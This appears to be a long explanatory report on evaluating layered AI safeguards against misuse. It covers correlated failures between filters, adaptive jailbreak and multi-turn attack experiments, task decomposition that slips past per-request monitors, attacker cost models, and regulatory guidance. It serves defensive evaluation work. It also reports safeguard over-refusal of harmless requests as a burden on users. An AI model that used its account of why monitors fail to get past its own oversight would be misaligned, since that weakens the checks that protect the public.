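If two layers each miss 10 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, 1 percent of attacks will get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.6, the figure rises to 1 + (0.6 × 9) = 6.4 percent, where 9 percent is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9. The second layer then stops 36 percent of the attacks that got past the first, but someone who multiplied the two test results would expect it to stop 90 percent.

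Even a weak correlation between failures matters when each layer rarely fails. With a correlation of 0.1, two layers that each miss 10 percent of attacks let through about twice as many as multiplying their miss rates would predict. If each misses only 1 percent, they let through about 11 times as many. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, similarly notes that when two physical barriers rarely fail by themselves, an unlikely event that disables both can cause most of their joint failures.

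Building the layers separately doesn't make them independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. The paper also cites work by Nogueira and colleagues on programs written by different AI models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

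Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked:

| Pair of safeguards | Misses of each alone | Product | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an AI reviewer | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI reviewers | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

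Multiplying the separate results worked for the first pair of safeguards but failed badly for the second, the two AI reviewers. The rate at which both reviewers missed the same case implies a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses, so together they protect only as well as about 1.3 independent layers. Yang found no clear advantage in using reviewers from different companies.

The good result for the fixed rules has limits. Nobody was trying to evade either safeguard, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules also missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud computing and similar systems, which they were not designed to cover. When Yang added rules for that area, the miss rate of the rule layer alone fell from 13.4 to 10 percent. But the whole system became no safer, because the new rules caught nothing that any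 combination of the old rules and three AI reviewers had missed.

Task decomposition makes layers especially likely to fail together. If every request in a divided task looks harmless, the model can comply and both filters can let the requests through for that same reason, and another filter that judges single requests probably would too. A stateful monitor has a better chance of catching the task because it can consider the requests together.

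### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

To use the formula, a tester needs to know how often two layers fail on the same input. The obvious experiment is to attack each layer separately and compare the results, but Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that this measures something else. They distinguish three quantities:

- **Shared tasks.** Do the same harmful tasks get past each layer when the attacker can adapt to each one separately?
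- **Shared inputs.** Do the layers fail on exactly the same input? This is the quantity in the formula.
- **The assembled system.** How often does an attacker succeed against all the layers working together?

For example, one filter might block garbled text and another might block a forbidden subject. A tester tries ten tasks against each filter separately and succeeds on the same five each time, so the correlation across tasks is perfect. But none of the successful inputs would get past both filters, because those that passed the first were clear sentences about the forbidden subject and those that passed the second were garbled.

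Even that wouldn't show the assembled system is safe. An attacker who faces both filters at once will look for a new input that passes both, and neither separate test would have included it. Such inputs may be common or very rare. The layers can also affect one another. If one safeguard rewrites a request or adds instructions to it, the later ones receive input that their own tests didn't cover.

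### An experiment with seven layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities with seven safeguards around one model. One was a classifier that checked both requests and answers. Two looked for signs of harm in the model's internal activity, and two looked for unusual text. The sixth reminded the model to refuse harmful requests, and the seventh ran several altered copies of each request and took a majority vote. They tried 100 harmful tasks, three times each, with automated attacks that adapted to the safeguard they faced.

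They ran two kinds of attack. The second made only about a thirtieth as many attempts per task as the first. These are the attack success rates when the model had at most one safeguard:

| Safeguard | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Classifier | 3% | 19% |
| Reminder to refuse | 75% | 7% |
| Vote over altered copies | 65% | 19% |
| Each of the other four | 72–75% | 21–24% |

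The classifier was by far the best layer against the first attack, but the second attack got past it six times as often with far fewer attempts. The second attack succeeded only slightly more often with no safeguard, so the classifier added little protection against it. The reminder to refuse did nothing against the first attack but was the best layer against the second. A developer who tested only one of these attacks could have kept the wrong safeguard.

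To get a baseline for the correlations between layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times with no safeguard. Any two runs tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.62. When they attacked each layer separately, only 5 of the 21 pairs of layers exceeded this average, by at most 0.026. The three estimates behind the average ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so no pair of layers was measurably more correlated than two runs of the attack without a safeguard.

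This doesn't mean that the layers failed independently, which would give a correlation near zero. Some tasks were easier than others, whichever safeguard was in place. Accounting for these differences in difficulty removed 71 percent of the average correlation among the 15 pairs without the classifier. The experiment therefore couldn't show which safeguards shared a weakness and which would work well together.

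In the test on 800 shared inputs from the attacks, however, four of the seven layers nearly always returned the same answer as the unprotected model. Two of those four blocked nothing, so the correlation between their results was 1. This would look like a shared blind spot to a tester who hadn't also run the inputs without a safeguard and so couldn't tell that neither layer had done anything.

### Predictions for the assembled system

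In the first attack, the classifier alone let through 3 percent, and all seven layers together let through 2 percent. That left too few successes for a useful comparison, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the other six layers without the classifier.

The attack succeeded on 57 percent of tasks against all six layers together, while multiplying its success rates against each layer alone predicts about 14 percent. The attack failed on about a quarter of the tasks even when the model had no safeguard, and multiplication counts those failures six times, as if each layer had caused them. A more careful prediction, which counts only the tasks on which every layer failed when tested alone, gives 47 percent. The best single layer let through 65 percent, so combining the layers did help, but by less than half as much as the more careful method predicted.

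Separate tests also underestimated how often the system would refuse harmless requests. The researchers sent it 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Tested separately, the seven layers refused 60 of them between them, so the assembled system was predicted to refuse 60. It refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused by itself. Two of the layers change what the model receives, and together they seem to have caused refusals that neither caused alone.

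Correlation should help honest users here. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that positive correlation makes a system less reliable than multiplication predicts when only one part has to work, but more reliable when every part does. A harmless request gets an answer only if every layer allows it, so users benefit when the layers wrongly refuse the same requests. If the layers had refused independently, 81 percent of harmless requests would have been answered, instead of 60 percent. Interactions between the assembled layers more than cancelled the benefit of correlation.

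The exact percentages are weak evidence about current products because both models that Alotaibi and Ahmed protected are old and small. The main one was Vicuna-7B and the other was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, both from 2023. They do not claim that the same pattern holds for the most capable models or for companies' own safeguards.

Llama 2 refused much more often than the other model, and the first attack succeeded on only about 15 percent of tasks with no safeguard. With so few successes, the correlation between repeated runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too unstable to serve as a baseline. Correlations are hardest to measure when safeguards work well, because there are few failures to compare. The six layers without the classifier again let through more than predicted, 6.3 percent instead of 1.3 percent.

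### What layers still add

A correlated layer is still useful if it stops attacks that the others miss. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, adding the second layer cuts successful attacks from 10 to 6.4 percent. Whether that is worth the extra cost and false refusals depends on the harm at stake. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) also reports partial protection. On a set of requests about catastrophic weapons, conventional attacks never got through the best layered system in the paper, but an attack designed for layered systems succeeded 71 percent of the time.

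Developers can also choose layers that make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic combined a classifier with a probe, a simple detector that reads the protected model's internal activity. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attempts to get past safeguards, the scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers. Together, the probe and the classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and they worked better than the two classifiers combined.

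Recorded attacks don't change in response to a new safeguard. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a probe caught 89 percent of plain harmful requests but none of those adapted to evade it. Anthropic used a different probe and different training data, however, and also had people attack the assembled system. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness. No single attack got the system to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

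In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05 percent of requests for refusal. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 83 percent in the seven-layer experiment, because that experiment used harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The trial still shows that a product with layered safeguards can remain usable for most people.

These results are better evidence about Anthropic's system than any figure obtained by multiplying separate failure rates, although they come from Anthropic itself. They also depend on what the testers counted as success, since an attacker who needs only one answer doesn't need an attack that works on all eight questions.

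## How an evaluation can include the attacker's other tools

Even a test that attacks an assembled product, like Anthropic's, shows little about an attacker who also has other models or tools. To find out about that attacker, evaluators have to measure what people can do with those tools, first without the product and then with it. The studies so far suggest six steps:

1. Define the harmful outcome and the attacker's skill, budget and access.
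2. List the kinds of component that such a person could obtain.
3. Choose the baselines: the existing tools alone, the tested system alone, and the tested system with the task divided.
4. Give testers the system together with the other components, and measure how often they succeed.
5. Measure how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users.
6. Repeat the test when someone releases a component that could change the result.

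### Defining the attacker and the harm

In its draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the standards agency NIST, recommends starting with a threat profile. The profile describes the attacker, the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, and how much the model could help with each task.

For cyberattacks, the institute says a model can increase harm in three ways: by letting an attacker attempt more attacks, by making each attempt more likely to succeed, or by letting more people attempt them. An attack success rate measures only the second. Suppose a model automates a task that takes 20 percent of the time in every operation. Each operation then takes 80 percent as long, so the attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same period. Harm could rise by about 25 percent even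 if the success rate stayed the same. The institute warns that this is a simplification, because the extra targets may be harder to attack, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers. Still, an evaluator who records hours of human work as well as successes can detect a gain like the one Klein described in the 2025 espionage campaign.

A review of attackers who cooperate, by Duddu, He and colleagues (June 2026), offers a more detailed way to specify an attacker. It is also called *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), but is separate from the review of software vulnerabilities with that name. The Duddu review describes attackers by their role, their objective, whether they actively break the rules, whether they adapt their methods, how much they know about the model and its training data, and how many queries they can make. The list was designed for attacks on models themselves, such as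 stealing a copy of one. To cover misuse, an evaluator would need to add the attacker's skill, time, money and other tools.

Testers usually can't carry out the real harm, so they need a safe substitute. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends one that is at least as easy as the real task. If skilled testers fail at an easier task, they would probably fail at the real one too, but failure at a harder task would show very little. When testers have less time or expertise than the attacker in the profile, the institute suggests compensating, for instance by giving them more access to the model or dividing the task for them.

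### Choosing the components

An attacker might use open-weight models with their refusals removed, adapters, image tools, security software, agent frameworks, search engines and other companies' closed models. An evaluator can start with the most capable example of each that fits the attacker's budget. Testing with only one weak model is not enough, because Mistral and Mixtral had nearly the same success rates alone, but a strong model's help raised those rates by very different amounts.

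The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends giving agents tools comparable to those a human expert would use. It also suggests reading records of practice runs to see which missing tools the agent tried to use, and then installing those tools. Evaluators should do this on practice tasks separate from the final test, because otherwise they might tune the pipeline to the test and overestimate how well it works elsewhere.

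Duddu and colleagues propose testing two attacks together when one supplies something that the other needs and the attacker doesn't already have. For five pairings that nobody had studied, they predicted that four would help the attacker and one would not. The predictions held, although one of the gains was small. In one case, an attacker had to choose which of two possibilities described the make-up of a model's training data. The attacker was right 55 percent of the time alone, and 93 percent of the time with a partner's imitation of the model.

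By the same reasoning, an attacker who already has full access to a model gains nothing from a partner who can only supply an imitation of it. An expert programmer may also gain little from a model that greatly helps a novice, so an evaluator may need separate results for experts and novices.

### How the baseline changes the result

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists, and misuse uplift is one way to measure it. The result depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as already existing. Suppose a test produced these figures:

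| What the attacker uses | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Search engine and ordinary software | 5% |
| All existing tools, including an open-weight model | 25% |
| Tested system alone | 2% |
| Tested system alone, with the task divided | 10% |
| Tested system and all existing tools | 40% |

An isolated test would measure only the 2 percent. The system's uplift over all existing tools is 15 points, but an evaluator who used only the search engine and ordinary software as the baseline would report 35. Subtracting the 2 percent from the 40 gives 38 points, which is the other tools' contribution rather than the system's uplift. The divided-task row shows that dividing the work helps somewhat even without a second model.

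In an early statement of its approach, the UK's AI Safety Institute described measuring uplift against "existing tools such as internet search". Today, a test with only that baseline would count help that an attacker could already get from an open-weight model as uplift from the new one.

A baseline that keeps improving can hide a growing danger. If each new model raises attackers' success rate by 4 percentage points over what they could achieve with the previous models, each release may look acceptable, but five releases add 20 points. Reporting the total success rate alongside the uplift, or keeping one baseline fixed at a particular date, would reveal this.

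Evaluators also can't add up the uplifts of separate components to get the total. In the cupboard example, an attacker with either half of the code gains 100 percentage points from the other half, so the two uplifts sum to 200 points although the success rate can't exceed 100 percent. If the baseline contains neither half, each half adds nothing by itself. Two developers could each use that baseline to show that their own product was harmless.

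The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI, uses a comparison of this kind. Signatories don't have to meet its requirements for protecting a model from theft if a more capable open-weight model is available. This exemption makes sense for an attacker who wants one model for everything, but a model that is less capable overall might still be better at one step of a pipeline.

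### Comparing attacks by cost

Success rates can mislead when one component is much cheaper than another. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who keeps trying needs 1/*p* attempts on average. The expected cost of one success is therefore

*c* ÷ *p*.

A strong model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 40 percent of the time costs $5 per success on average. A weak model that costs 5 cents per attempt and succeeds 1 percent of the time also costs $5 per success. The strong model's success rate is 40 times as high, but an attacker who can keep trying would pay the same per success with either model.

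Which model gives the attacker a better chance also depends on the budget. With $1, an attacker can't afford one attempt with the strong model but can make 20 with the weak one, for an 18 percent chance of success. With $4, the attacker can make two attempts with the strong model, for a 64 percent chance, or 80 with the weak one, for a 55 percent chance.

The formula leaves out the cost of checking whether an attempt succeeded. That cost may be close to zero for a program that either runs or crashes, but a novice may be unable to tell a correct scientific answer from a plausible wrong one. If checking each attempt costs $1, the expected cost rises to $3 ÷ 0.4 = $7.50 for the strong model and $1.05 ÷ 0.01 = $105 for the weak one.

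It also assumes that attempts are independent. A weak model with a 1 percent success rate might have a 1 percent chance on every task, or it might always solve one task in a hundred and never solve the others. In the second case, more attempts would not help with the other 99. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by having the model try each task ten times. The model would solve about 10 percent of the tasks at least once in the first case, but only 1 percent in the second.

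Failures can also expose the attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute contrasts testing an attack on one's own computer, where failures cost little, with using it against a closely monitored target. Suppose each failed attempt has a 2 percent chance of getting the attacker caught. The chance of succeeding first is

*p* ÷ (*p* + 0.02 × (1 − *p*)),

which is 97 percent for the strong model but only 34 percent for the weak one. Account monitoring could therefore make the weak model much less useful if it ran on a company's servers, but not if the attacker ran it privately.

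A pipeline costs the attacker less per success if they can detect each failure as it happens. Suppose two steps each cost $1 and work half the time. An attacker who can check each step repeats only the one that failed, and pays $4 per success on average. If they can check only the final result, they have to repeat both steps, and the average rises to $2 ÷ 0.25 = $8.

These figures leave out the cost of building the pipeline. A pipeline that costs $10,000 to build adds $1,000 to the cost of each attack if it is used for ten attacks, but only $1 if it is used for 10,000. Evaluators should therefore report the setup cost separately from the cost of each new attempt.

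### How many tasks a test needs

Even a well-designed test gives an uncertain answer if it contains few tasks. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent tasks, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

A rate of 40 percent has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way when measured on 300 tasks, and nearly 14 points when measured on 50.

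Uplift is less certain than either of the rates it comes from. If attackers succeed on 40 percent of 300 tasks with the tested system, and on 30 percent of another 300 without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7.6, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 2 to 18. Using the same tasks for both measurements usually narrows this range, because some tasks are hard with or without the system.

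Similar tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. In the coding test by Jones and colleagues, for instance, the 300 examples shared 100 programming questions. If the three attempts on each question always succeeded or failed together, the test would be only as informative as one with 100 tasks. The margin of error for a 40 percent rate would then be 9.6 percentage points instead of 5.5. In AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse results. That would make such assumptions visible.

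Even if testers fail on all 300 independent tasks, the true success rate could be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, an attacker who automated 10,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times.

These margins of error account only for chance in which tasks were picked for the test. They don't account for an unreliable judge, or for testers who missed a better combination of tools.

### Why a change of test can change the ranking

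In May 2026, the networking company Cisco published a comparison of 15 closed models from five developers. It tested each model with single requests, then with conversations in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026), attack success rates ranged from 2.2 to 64.9 percent in the first test and from 7.9 to 88.3 percent in the second. These are six of the results:

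| Model | One turn | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had nearly the same attack success rate in the first test, but in the second, Nova had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut its attack success rate over several turns from 88.3 to 43.5 percent.

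An attacker who is allowed several messages can stop after the first, so extra turns alone should never make an attack less successful. Nova's fall from 34.1 to 7.9 percent must therefore reflect different requests or methods of attack in the two tests. Cisco also sells products for protecting AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that the models need outside protection.

Cisco proposes a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which would apply to eight of the 15 models. This could help a buyer notice that one score is not enough. Some of Cisco's attacks divided a request into parts, but none used a second model to do the parts that the first refused. A test of combinations could change the rankings again. In the study by Brown and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks best, but it was also the model on which dividing the question helped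 the attacker most.

### Measuring the burden on legitimate users

An evaluator can usually reduce attack success by making a system refuse more, so the same report should show how the added refusals affect legitimate users. It should include a separate figure for people whose work resembles an attacker's, as in the study by Sun and colleagues.

It also helps to test whole jobs instead of single requests. Suppose a security analyst's job has ten steps and the model wrongly refuses each one 10 percent of the time. If the refusals are independent, the analyst has only a 35 percent chance of completing the job without a refusal (0.9 to the tenth power). Honest users can also turn to other tools, as Hugging Face's staff did when they switched to an open-weight model, so the evaluator could record how many finish the job and how much longer it takes them.

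### When to repeat a test

Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations for as long as a model is in use, because any newly released model could create new risks. A full test after every release would be impractical, but evaluators could run a small one whenever a new component clearly outperforms the best of its kind in the original test. If they have kept the strong model's answers, they can give these to the new weak model without querying the strong model again. Reusing old answers may underestimate the danger, because the new model might have asked better questions.

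Companies that sign the EU code must review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think their safeguards have become materially less effective. They also run lighter tests at points they choose, based for example on time, computing power or the number of users. Twelve months would be a long time to wait if open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones. A company could make the release of a much better open-weight model one of its test points.

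### What official guidance asks for

The US draft comes close to recommending tests of combinations, but none of its main recommended practices explicitly includes testing a model together with another company's. In the draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to compare a model's risk with that of tools attackers already have, including other models. The institute also acknowledges that someone might request pieces of code that are harmful only when combined, and that biological risks may depend on how a model interacts with new biotechnology tools.

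In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked the US AI Safety Institute to address misuse that spreads through systems of several agents. The second draft of the institute's guidelines discusses agents that carry out whole attacks, but mostly treats them as uses of a single model. The guidelines are voluntary, and the public could comment on that draft until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

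The EU code gives evaluators a stronger basis for such tests. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must match what potential misusers could do to bring out a model's abilities, for example by adding software around the model, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. The code also directs companies to gather information from outside the model, such as the capabilities of other models on the market, and use it when designing their tests. Under its introductory principles, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assessments should also consider other software into which the model may foreseeably be integrated.

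Together, these provisions seem to cover an attacker who pairs the tested model with an open-weight one, since many potential misusers could do that. But a company could also read "tools" as search engines and programs, and test only those. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce against developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before the rules took effect, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

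The UK AI Security Institute leaves more to the developer. Its principles call for developers to state the attackers and assumptions, get outside help with gathering or checking the evidence, and reassess the safeguards regularly. The institute's summary of these steps doesn't mention an attacker's other models, but a developer who followed the principles carefully would have to write down any assumption that the attacker has no other models, and a reviewer could then challenge it. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* shows how evaluation results can support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

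There is less evidence about what developers do. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight of them. It found reports of cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text a model could process, and of tests on weapons-related subjects that gave models five attempts. These methods show more of what one model can do, but they don't measure what it adds to another. Cisco's researchers also reviewed public benchmarks and model cards, the reports that developers publish with new models (also called system cards). They found that none captured the effect of Grok's reasoning setting. If such documents can miss the effect of a setting in the developer's own product, they may easily miss the effect of someone else's product.

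Jones and colleagues, Brown and colleagues and the Microsoft team published the most direct measurements of combined tools in research papers rather than system cards. A developer could fill part of this gap by adding to each card the success rate with existing tools alone, the rate with the new model added, and the date the evaluator chose those tools.

### Too many possible combinations

Evaluators can't test every combination, since just 20 components form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million combinations in total. They can instead give testers all the components at once, but testers with limited time may never find the most dangerous combination.

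Random sampling can show whether dangerous combinations are common. If an evaluator tests 59 chosen at random and none exceeds an agreed limit, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all combinations exceed it, assuming each test is reliable. But the result doesn't show how bad any that do might be, and attackers don't choose at random. It would be more useful to focus mainly on combinations in which one component supplies what another lacks, and use a smaller random sample to look for surprises.

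The result would still be a lower bound, because a determined attacker might find something better. The evaluator should report how long the testers searched and whether they were still finding improvements when they stopped. If the success rate was still rising on the last day, further searching could make the attack much stronger.

Future tools are harder to include in an evaluation than current ones. The EU code requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements in a model's capabilities, tests that missed some of what it can do, and safeguards that people get around. A developer could estimate part of that margin by using one of its own unreleased or restricted models, with the refusals removed, as a stand-in for the next year's open-weight models. The stand-in should be more capable than today's open-weight models. It should also be less capable than the tested system, which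 would otherwise provide little uplift to measure.

### Who could test rival companies' models together

A developer can run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it normally cannot get a version of a rival's closed model without safeguards. It may also hesitate to publish results that make a rival look bad, or that show how useful its own model is to attackers who already have access to the rival's.

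An outside body that worked with several companies could avoid some of these problems. The EU code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, once those models are on the market. Models at least as safe as one already assessed are exempt. Companies may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies also need outside evaluators for tests before release, unless the model is comparably safe or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

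These rules give evaluators access to each company's models, but using two companies' models in one experiment would probably require a separate agreement. The companies could agree in advance on the tasks, the baselines and how to report the result. Because the uplifts from individual components can add up to more than the total uplift, the evaluator should publish the rate for the whole combination and the rate with each component removed in turn. Otherwise, each company could choose the comparison that made its own contribution look smallest.

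A shared body would also attract thieves, because it would hold weakly guarded models, lists of dangerous tasks and records of successful attacks in one place. Government institutes may have better security and know more about real attackers, but companies and foreign governments may be reluctant to trust them. Sharing test methods and software instead of models would be safer, and the EU code encourages this, but each company would still test only the combinations it could assemble itself.

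### Publishing results without helping attackers

A detailed report on a successful combination of tools could show attackers how to repeat it. Security researchers face a similar problem with software flaws, and usually tell the developer before they tell the public. The EU code adapts this practice and limits the delay. A company can't hold up an evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

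Six weeks may be enough to repair a filter, but it won't help much when the attack uses only harmless answers and an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw, because there may be nothing to repair. In that case, the evaluator could publish the type of harm, the kinds of component used, the baselines, and the success rates with their margins of error, and share the prompts and full records only with the affected developers and a few trusted evaluators.

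The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly recommends that developers publish as much detail about their methods and results as they can without creating a risk to public safety. It also recommends legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. This protection is especially important for tests that combine tools, because they may involve several companies' terms of service.

Withholding the method makes the result harder to check. Critics of Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign complained about missing technical details, and a claim that two models are dangerous together would deserve the same suspicion if it were published without its method. A second team could repeat the experiment under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether it got a similar rate. If the first team gave the second team its tasks and scoring rules before starting, readers would also know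 that it hadn't chosen them afterwards to produce a more striking figure.
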